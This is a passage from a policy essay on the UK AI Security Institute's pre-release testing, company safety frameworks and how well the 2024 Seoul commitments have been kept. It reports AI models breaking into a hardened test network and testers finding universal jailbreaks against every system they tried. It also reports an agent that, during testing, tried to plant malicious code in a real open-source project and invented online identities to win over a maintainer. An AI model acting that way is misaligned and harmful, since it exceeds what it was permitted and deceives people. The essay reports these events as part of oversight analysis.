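
GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, the figure most newspapers reported. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, none of which AISI had seen on its earlier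 networks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and that a model solved it the first time the institute used it.

AISI published many caveats. No human defenders watched the network, and one important Windows protection was switched off because it worked badly in the simulation. Most real organisations also rely on cloud services, which Zero Energy lacked. The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let a model reach protected systems without breaking into the outer ones. The models skipped part of the intended attack as a result, although they still had to defeat hardened services with no planted weakness. AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results.

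OpenAI decided what to do about the model. It said it had released GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and that users who wanted wider access had to pass an additional review. AISI did not approve the release and had no power to stop it. It shared its findings with the prime minister before publishing them, and the NCSC urged British organisations to reassess their defences. The state therefore aimed its practical response at the possible victims of an attack.

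Such testing is itself risky. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and with the developers' filters disabled. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to win over one of its maintainers. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

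### What the frameworks do for AISI's tests

AISI has no official list of unacceptable capabilities, so a worrying finding, such as that a model can break into a hardened network, doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. The companies' frameworks partly fill that gap, because a test result can show whether a model has crossed a company's threshold.

Zero Energy illustrates this. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, a model can reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity by devising and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A critical model needs safeguards even while still in development. AISI gave the models a single goal and a hardened network and reported that they invented new techniques, which looks uncomfortably close to OpenAI's definition.

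OpenAI could reasonably answer that one small network with a faulty router does not settle whether the threshold has been met. But OpenAI would be judging a threshold that it wrote itself, and AISI can only supply evidence for that decision.

The same applies in biology. One of OpenAI's 2023 thresholds concerned help for people with basic training. AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of testing and found that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* adds that AISI did not intend the report to make policy recommendations. Making a weapon also requires much more than succeeding at laboratory work, so a company could accept the finding and still conclude that its threshold had not been crossed.

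AISI also tests safeguards, another part of the frameworks. Its experts look for "universal jailbreaks", general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Anthropic's first RSP required ASL-3 models to withstand this sort of attacker, a determined team with several hours to spare.

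### What AISI's research did for the frameworks

AISI also influenced the companies. Its clearest attempt to do so was *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, which Marie Buhl, Ben Bucknall and Tammy Masterson published in March 2025. The paper divides a good framework into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, reducing them, and governing the process inside the company. For each part, it collects practices from companies, governments and researchers. Much of AISI's advice to companies was therefore to do what the more careful ones were already doing, as in the government's 2023 list. Companies that had promised at Seoul to publish a framework were due to do so by February 2025, so the paper came too late for their first versions but could guide their revisions.

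AISI's work on safety cases was more ambitious. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. British regulators have long required them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Unlike a safety framework, which covers a company's models in general, a safety case has to show why one particular model is acceptable.

In 2024 Buhl and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, worked with colleagues inside and outside the institute on a template for one such argument: that a model is too weak to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer would:

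1. list the ways in which the model could cause serious harm, such as by helping a novice to attack a company
2. choose tasks that a model would have to manage before it could cause each kind of harm
3. specify how hard the testers must try to bring out the model's abilities, including the tools and number of attempts it gets
4. show that the model fails the tasks under those conditions, and argue that no important route to harm is missing from the list

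Setting out the argument in steps makes it easier to see where it fails. A developer could not use the template for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the fourth step would fail if Zero Energy were one of the tasks. The developer would instead have to argue that its safeguards keep malicious users from using the ability, and address AISI's record of getting past safeguards.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concludes that developers could build rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, though safety cases for future systems would probably require research breakthroughs. It is hard to list every way a model might cause harm, because nobody fully understands how these models work inside and people use them for almost anything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, raised a different objection in 2025. He expected that companies would be unable to make an honest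 case that their most powerful models were safe, and thought that requiring one would encourage advocacy. He preferred reports that simply estimate the risk.

Two large developers have adopted parts of the safety case approach. When Anthropic revised its RSP in October 2024, it said that safety cases and similar procedures from high-reliability industries had inspired its new system of internal reports. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, a governance body in the company must approve the safety case for a model that has passed a threshold before the model goes on general release. Neither company credited AISI, and both could have taken the idea from the nuclear or aviation industry. Anthropic also made its change before AISI's researchers published their safety case template. The public evidence does not show that AISI caused either change, though it probably helped to make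 the idea respectable in the field. Papers such as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) still cite the template.

*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AISI published technical advice on gaps in how developers evaluate models during training. AISI is also due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

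### Staff from the companies

AISI needed specialists from outside the civil service to do this work. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford and taken on 23 new researchers. Irving came from Google DeepMind and, before that, OpenAI. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. They knew how companies train and test models, and which questions a company would find hard to answer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count this recruitment among AISI's successes, given that AISI pays less than the private sector.

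Such people may also bring the companies' assumptions with them. AISI's threat models resemble those in the companies' frameworks, perhaps partly because some of the same people have worked on both. AISI also pays less than the labs, so a researcher may expect to return to one and therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason, and Zero Energy was unfavourable to OpenAI.

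The best-known moves involving Anthropic were from government to the company. Sunak became a senior adviser there after leaving office. In the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the officials who vet such jobs noted that he had introduced policies that people could see as benefiting Anthropic, and considered whether he might give it unfair access to government. Matt Clifford, who had helped Sunak organise the Bletchley summit, took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a government agency that funds research. In September 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government what it had done to assess that conflict of interest.

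AISI has been slower to make time for Parliament. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter from the same month, Byrne (2026) complained that his Commons committee had asked to meet AISI almost two months earlier, and that AISI had only just replied, offering a date when MPs would be away. AISI's September letter about Mythos 5.1 described "daily conversation" with industry partners. AISI needs to talk to the companies whose models it tests, but it has no statutory basis, so Parliament is one of its few formal ties to the public.

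### Trust or legal powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation that studies AI and society, argued in 2024 that, under voluntary access, companies could decide what AISI saw and when, and AISI could do little if it found something alarming. It wanted the law to guarantee access and to let public bodies keep an unsafe product off the market. The institute still held this view in October 2026, when Narayan announced a set of measures on AI threats. Its UK policy lead, Nuala Polo, told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

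Ministers reply that compulsory testing could leave AISI with fewer models to test. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, argued in December 2026 that Britain might lose access to models from the US and China if it forced companies to submit to testing. He said that having rules and no one to regulate would be just as bad as having all the companies and no rules (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Britain does have limited leverage. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) observe in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that it lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets.

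Trust has also given AISI unusually deep access. A statute probably would not have produced the GPT-5 exercise, in which OpenAI showed AISI its monitor's reasoning and fixed faults as AISI found them. A company legally required to give access could wait until the day before release and hand over the finished model.

That is a good reason to keep the cooperation, but a weaker reason not to have a law. Bank supervisors have legal powers and still talk to banks every day, and a legal minimum would not stop a company from offering more. The voluntary system also failed in September 2026, as its critics had feared, when Anthropic released a major model that AISI had not seen. A law might not have prevented this. Anthropic would have had to choose between British law and the wishes of the US government, and could have kept the model out of Britain. But it would have had to make that choice openly,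 and ministers would have known in advance what would happen next.

### The law that has not arrived

The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised to legislate. Kyle repeated the promise in February 2025 in a written statement, UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025). He said the government would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most powerful systems, build on the voluntary commitments made at Seoul, and strengthen AISI.

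As of early December 2026, the government had not introduced that bill. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's programme for the session, did not mention an AI bill, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. The government did not revive the bill after Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. In September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban artificial superintelligence. It lacks government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* rates its chances as poor.

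The nearest thing to a new power is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not yet passed at the start of December. Ministers tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent a repeat, with the details left to later regulations. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause much more broadly, as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Smith is right, Britain could gain a power to demand tests through a cyber security bill without passing an AI bill, though much would depend on the later regulations.

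*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator could require independent checks, pause dangerous training and block a release. Separating the two bodies would let AISI keep its working relationship with the companies while the regulator handled enforcement.

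Burnham instead called on 30 November for an international agreement on AI safety, which he hopes to reach during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

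### How far AISI relies on the companies

The companies still set the thresholds. AISI designs its own tests and decides how hard they are, but no one is obliged to act on the results unless a company has promised to. The Commons committee heard that developers apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

Britain's position has changed most since 2023 on checking. AISI, a public body with its own experts, now tests many of the leading models before release, sometimes with their safeguards removed. But it tests only what companies give it. It also mainly tests models, so many of the promises in a framework go unexamined. For example, although a successful attack on Zero Energy reveals a great deal about GPT-6.2 Astra, it provides very little evidence of whether OpenAI's internal safety group did its job.

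A company that breaks its own framework or withholds a model faces no legal penalty from AISI. Anthropic received some bad press over Mythos 5.1. Such publicity may matter more when backed by test results from a respected government laboratory, but AISI relies on the same companies for access to their next models.

Each company can still rewrite its framework without asking AISI. The access agreements are also voluntary, and in September 2026 the White House showed that it could interrupt them with a request, even though the US government had no part in them.

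## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments agreed at Seoul in 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are voluntary promises that 16 AI companies made in May 2024. The main one was to publish a safety framework before the next international AI summit, in France in February 2025. The companies also agreed in outline what the framework would contain. Seven months earlier, the UK had only asked a handful of companies to describe whatever policies they had.

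The British and South Korean governments co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit and announced the commitments on its opening day, 21 May. Nine of the original signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the others as Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more companies joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit. According to MLex (2025), they were Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI.

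The commitments have no legal force. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to follow a set of "voluntary commitments". The document names no regulator, penalty or court, and the UK government lists it as guidance on its website. On the same day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a Seoul Declaration in which they only "note" the commitments, according to the text in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

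Several supporters quoted by the British government expected laws to follow. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the commitments, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. The government was less forthcoming. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, reporters asked DSIT when it would push for mandatory commitments, given that three companies had reportedly not given AISI early access to their models. DSIT replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

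### The eight paragraphs

Paragraphs I to V are about managing risk, paragraph VI is about accountability inside the company, and paragraphs VII and VIII are about openness to outsiders. In plain words, each company promises the following:

- I, risk assessment: to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with the results of outside tests where appropriate.
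- II, thresholds: to set out the point at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to monitor how close its models are. It should seek input from trusted parties such as its home government, respect international agreements that this government has joined, explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples.
- III, mitigations: to explain how it will choose and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights.
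- IV, reaching a threshold: to set out what it will do if a model reaches one. It will continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, where no mitigation can achieve this, it will not develop or deploy the model at all.
- V, investment: to keep improving its ability to do all this, and to take account of new science and international standards.
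- VI, internal accountability: to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources needed to keep the first five promises.
- VII, public transparency: to report on how it is carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. It should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, as appropriate.
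- VIII, outsiders: to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public help to assess its models, its framework and its adherence to that framework.

The commitments apply only to frontier AI, which, read strictly, is a large exemption. A company whose best model is a year behind the leaders could say that it has no frontier models and so nothing to test against its thresholds, though it would still have promised to publish a framework.

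### How much came from the three existing frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, though Google DeepMind's was only four days old. Paragraphs II to IV of the commitments closely match all three frameworks. Where the frameworks differed, the companies at Seoul usually promised something that all three developers could already meet.

Thresholds are the clearest example of the link between the companies' frameworks and the Seoul commitments. A note to the commitments lets companies define thresholds by what a model can do, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind had, or by the level of risk, as OpenAI had. Companies may also consider the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. All three companies' frameworks also included a way to monitor how close a model was to a threshold. Anthropic built a margin into its tests, OpenAI (2023) planned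 to forecast how risks would develop, and Google DeepMind (2024) planned "early warning" tests to flag a model likely to reach a critical level before the next round of testing. OpenAI also gave a rationale for each of its risk levels, much as signatories would later have to explain how they had decided on their thresholds.

Paragraph III gives changing how a system behaves and protecting its weights as examples of safeguards. These correspond to the deployment and security measures in all three frameworks. Anthropic had listed its safeguards in advance, but the commitments only required signatories to explain how they would identify theirs, which suited OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

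The rule about remaining risk in paragraph IV generalizes OpenAI's limits on a model's score after mitigation. The promise not to develop a model at all is closer to Anthropic's commitment to pause training. Google DeepMind's framework matches paragraph IV less closely, because the company could respond to a warning by adding more precise tests instead of putting the model on hold.

People who followed the negotiations or the frameworks have described the same link. Ritchie and colleagues write that the commitments drew inspiration from the three companies' frameworks. METR first compared those frameworks in August 2024 and presented them as more detailed versions of what the companies had promised at Seoul. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, wrote in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies."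 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Anna Makanju, said that the commitments would spread practices like the Preparedness Framework, though she had an interest in presenting her company's document as the model.

None of these people has published an account of the drafting, and the three frameworks are not independent of one another. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* points out that OpenAI's framework has a similar structure to METR's outline of a responsible scaling policy, and METR had advised Anthropic too. British officials could also have written most of paragraphs II to IV from their own 2023 paper alone. It is safer to credit the ideas to the small group of people around METR and the three companies than to say that officials copied any one document.

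### The list taken from the White House

Copying is much easier to show in the text before the eight paragraphs, where the companies also promise to implement eight "current best practices". These are the eight White House commitments of July 2023, in the same order and mostly in the same words. Both lists include a promise to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The British government acknowledged that the Seoul commitments built on the American ones and on the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, a G7 code for AI developers.

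The differences mostly make the promises narrower or vaguer. In the White House version, red teams had to examine misuse, national security and societal risks such as bias. At Seoul the companies promised red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". They had told the White House they would work towards sharing information "among companies and governments", but the Seoul list does not name the recipients. Their public reports no longer had to discuss fairness and bias. The Seoul list keeps research on societal risks but drops the earlier references to discrimination and privacy.

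Even so, the list now applied to companies such as Mistral, Naver and Zhipu, which had not made the American promises. It had also gained status. The British government had said in October 2023 that best practices did not yet exist, but it now announced a document that described this older list as best practices.

### What the governments added

The most useful addition was a deadline for publishing a framework. Thirteen of the 16 companies had no framework in May 2024, and the other three companies' policies did not require them to write one. The deadline also gave outsiders one promise they could check without access to the companies, because they could see whether each signatory had published a framework by the French summit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had not done so, including all three Chinese companies.

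Under paragraph II, companies should also seek input on where to set their thresholds from their home government, meaning that of the country where they are headquartered. None of the three frameworks had required companies to consult a government about this, although Google DeepMind was exploring whether to alert outside bodies when a model reached a threshold.

This definition gave the UK almost no role in its own scheme. The UK was home to none of the 16 companies, unless one counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Nine of the companies were based in the US and two in South Korea. Companies in different countries would also take advice from governments with different ideas about what is intolerable. Zhipu, for example, would take advice from the Chinese government. The only common reference point was the international agreements those governments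 had joined, none of which set a threshold for AI models.

Finally, the promise not to develop a model whose risks cannot be controlled now covered companies in six countries, including China. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a similar Chinese initiative in 2024, in which 17 developers promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout a model's life. Their pledge is less specific than paragraph IV, but it suggests that the idea was acceptable to many more Chinese developers than the few that signed at Seoul.

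### How much room the wording leaves

The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the commitments. It qualifies testing before and during training, the use of outside evaluations, input from home governments and the private sharing of details that a company withholds from the public. Each company decides what is appropriate. The commitments also state that companies "will" set thresholds, but use the weaker "should" for the requirements that thresholds reflect outside input, respect international agreements and come with an explanation.

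Some of this flexibility is reasonable. Testing every small training run for catastrophic risks would waste effort, and publishing every detail of a company's security would help thieves. Even with the wording "how, if at all", a company that lets no outsider assess its models has to say so in public.

The commitments let companies change their approach to meeting them if they publish an update with their reasons, and this right is harder to assess. Since the science was immature, a ban on changes would have locked in poor tests. But a company can also use the right to loosen a threshold just as a model approaches it, and no one else has to accept its reasons. The right covers a company's approach and not the promises themselves, so a company could not drop thresholds altogether, but it can rewrite almost everything else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is organised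 around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. The AI Safety Levels were the core of the 2023 version, but the 2026 version's notes on them are in an appendix.

The wording of the commitments guarantees little, because a company could address every paragraph and still release a model that coaches a novice through making a known virus. Suppose the company declares a risk intolerable only if a model connected to laboratory equipment can produce a pandemic virus from start to finish with no human help, on the grounds that a human participant might fail or back out. It tests each model before release and finds that none can do this. It lists the safeguards it would consider and promises to stop development if a model ever gains this ability and the safeguards prove inadequate. It puts a manager in charge with a budget, shows the policy to its home government, publishes its results and states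 that no outsiders assess its models. This policy would allow the release of the coaching model because the novice still does the laboratory work.

The threshold in this example resembles the "critical" level in OpenAI's 2023 framework, at which development had to stop. That level included a model that could complete the whole process unaided. OpenAI had also promised not to deploy a model at the lower "high" level, which covered help for people with only basic training. The imaginary company's framework omits that lower level.

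Stein-Perlman saw this problem in May 2024, when he called the location of the thresholds and the strength of the mitigations "absolutely crucial" but thought they were hard to evaluate or make commitments about. He also regretted that the companies had promised nothing specific about using models internally, where he thought much of the risk might lie. Publishing the frameworks should offer some protection, because rivals and researchers can then criticise weak thresholds. Stein-Perlman doubted that they would, since hardly anyone seemed to study the existing frameworks. Researchers have since studied them closely, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them.

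### The governments' promise of shared thresholds

A threshold set by governments would have closed much of this gap, and governments said they would work on one. On 22 May, the day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without mitigations. They hoped to have proposals ready to consider before the French summit.

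The ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. One was meaningful help for terrorists and other non-state groups with chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model's ability to escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. Company frameworks already covered many of these risks, including biological weapons and self-copying. The ministers could have added agreement on what level of help or autonomy was unacceptable.

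The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the ministers' statement as a first-of-its-kind agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* accepted that description. The statement's own wording was weaker, describing a plan to collaborate and "the ambition of developing proposals". Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, said that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out where risks became severe.

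Under Paragraph II, companies' thresholds should align with international agreements that their home governments have joined, which could have tied the thresholds to what ministers agreed. If ministers had agreed that coaching a novice to make a virus was a severe risk, the company in the example would have had trouble defending its threshold. The agreement would still not have covered Zhipu, because its home government, China, took part in the talks but did not sign the statement.

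Work on risk thresholds had reached the stage of discussion among experts by the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes how AISI and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office, among others. They considered whether AI could have numerical limits like those in aviation, where American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. Sceptics said that frontier models keep changing, have many uses and provide little data on past accidents. Others answered that the nuclear industry was also new when people began discussing limits for it.

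The participants noticed that developers were already converging on the same dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. They warned against groupthink, and against treating a threshold as a purely technical matter when it depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. The session left basic questions open, including how to measure each type of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. AISI and the OECD invited further research.

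The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. The UK had publicised the promise more than any other government, but it and the US declined to sign the declaration, the main agreement at the summit where the promise fell due. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* observes that speakers in Paris stressed AI's benefits over its risks, which left the goals of the Seoul commitments in doubt.

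Governments did not agree on thresholds at the next summit either, in New Delhi in February 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published the same month, describes thresholds as a central part of risk management, but the ones it compares belong to companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. In 2025 several developers, each applying its own thresholds, had announced that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had still not settled the question of thresholds, which they had set themselves at Seoul, when Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on AI safety in November 2026.

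### The four questions, from the text alone

Each company sets its own thresholds. The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, reads the promise as covering risks that the company itself deems intolerable. Home governments may comment where appropriate, but they have no veto. Neither the British nor the South Korean government named a capability that every signatory must treat as dangerous.

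Each company also does most of the checking itself. It assesses its models, decides whether the remaining risk is below the threshold and reports on its own conduct. Under the commitments, it should consider outside evaluations as appropriate, but it doesn't have to commission any or give outside evaluators access to a model before release. No public body is responsible for collecting the frameworks or judging whether they are adequate.

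Breaching the commitments has no stated consequence. The governments did not even provide for removing a company from the list of signatories, so a company that never publishes a framework can stay on it.

A company can rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes its reasons. The commitments themselves have been more stable. The British government's page on them records only one change since May 2024, the addition of the four companies that joined in February 2025.

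## How signatories have kept the Seoul commitments

Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, and the number was still twelve a year later. METR named the twelve in December 2025, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, gives the same total for early 2026. All the companies METR named are signatories, so the eight signatories missing from its list are those that had not published a framework.

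| Home country | Published a framework | Had not published one by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection |
| China | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | None |
| France | None | Mistral AI |

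Nine of the eleven American signatories kept this promise, but only three of the nine others did. Inflection had a partial excuse, since most of its staff had left for Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral, which is based in Paris, missed the deadline set for the summit there.

The count of twelve for February 2025 is also generous because it includes xAI's document, which was marked as a draft and covered only future models. xAI promised a final version within three months but published it after about six.

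### What the twelve frameworks contain

At Seoul, companies promised safety frameworks that would set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also committed to stopping if they could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds. In December 2025, METR recorded which frameworks contained these elements.

| Element | Frameworks without it |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
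| Conditions for halting deployment | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

That leaves six companies with all three: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first row may be slightly unfair, because METR did not count thresholds defined by the level of risk, which signatories can also use. Cohere's framework is the furthest from what the governments intended. It mainly covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and discriminatory outputs, rather than the catastrophic harms that the other companies' frameworks address.

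METR recorded whether an element was present, while Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much each framework committed its company to do. They drew 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored all twelve frameworks on each. They published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

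The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Part of risk management | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
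| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The peer ceiling is more informative than the ranking because a company can't call a practice impossible when a competitor has already adopted it. A company might fairly object to a comparison with nuclear power, which has had decades to develop its methods, and that benchmark came from an earlier paper led by one of the study's authors. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow practices from banks and airlines without any new AI research. Only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

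The companies also fell short on central parts of what they promised at Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a condition an outsider could measure. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed. For loss of control over AI, the companies mainly described research they hoped to do.

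Some companies also judged their models' risks relative to competitors' models. Meta's thresholds, for instance, depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a dangerous ability may not meet the threshold if people can already get it elsewhere. If every company reasons this way, each new release makes the next one look less risky.

Stelling and colleagues read the companies' frameworks but did not investigate their conduct. A company might be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests. They concluded that the frameworks were more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

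### A comparison with the White House commitments

A study of the White House commitments came closer to measuring what companies did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point for an indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence of meeting it.

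The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. Some of the 16 also barely develop models of their own, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The researchers blamed the design of the commitments for much of this. The White House had asked for public promises but created no way to check whether companies had kept them.

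The 53% average does not show that companies kept their White House promises better than their Seoul ones, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for any published evidence of an action, whereas SaferAI marked frameworks against an ideal that no company had promised to meet. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they had done to meet it. The governments at Seoul had also asked for public reporting but set no deadline, and the best-known dispute about the commitments was over this missing deadline.

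### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. Anyone could use it, but Google labelled it "experimental" and did not publish a model card, the document in which developers usually report a model's abilities and safety tests. In early April the company told TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety and would publish the card once the model was generally available.

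Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside researchers complained that it contained little about dangerous capabilities and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed on 28 April.

Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. At Seoul, it had also promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to be open about how it was carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part outsiders played in testing.

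In an open letter in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its promises. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, was among those who signed it. The parliamentarians argued that calling a publicly available model experimental did not release Google from those promises. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to set deadlines for its safety reports, and to say which outside bodies had tested each model and when.

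Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It added that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks, some of them by AISI and other outside testers.

The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the word "experimental", because a model can help someone attack a computer network whether or not it is labelled unfinished. The missing information also mattered, because Google later reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered its early warning for a cyber threshold. The public had been using the model for weeks before it could read a proper account of the tests.

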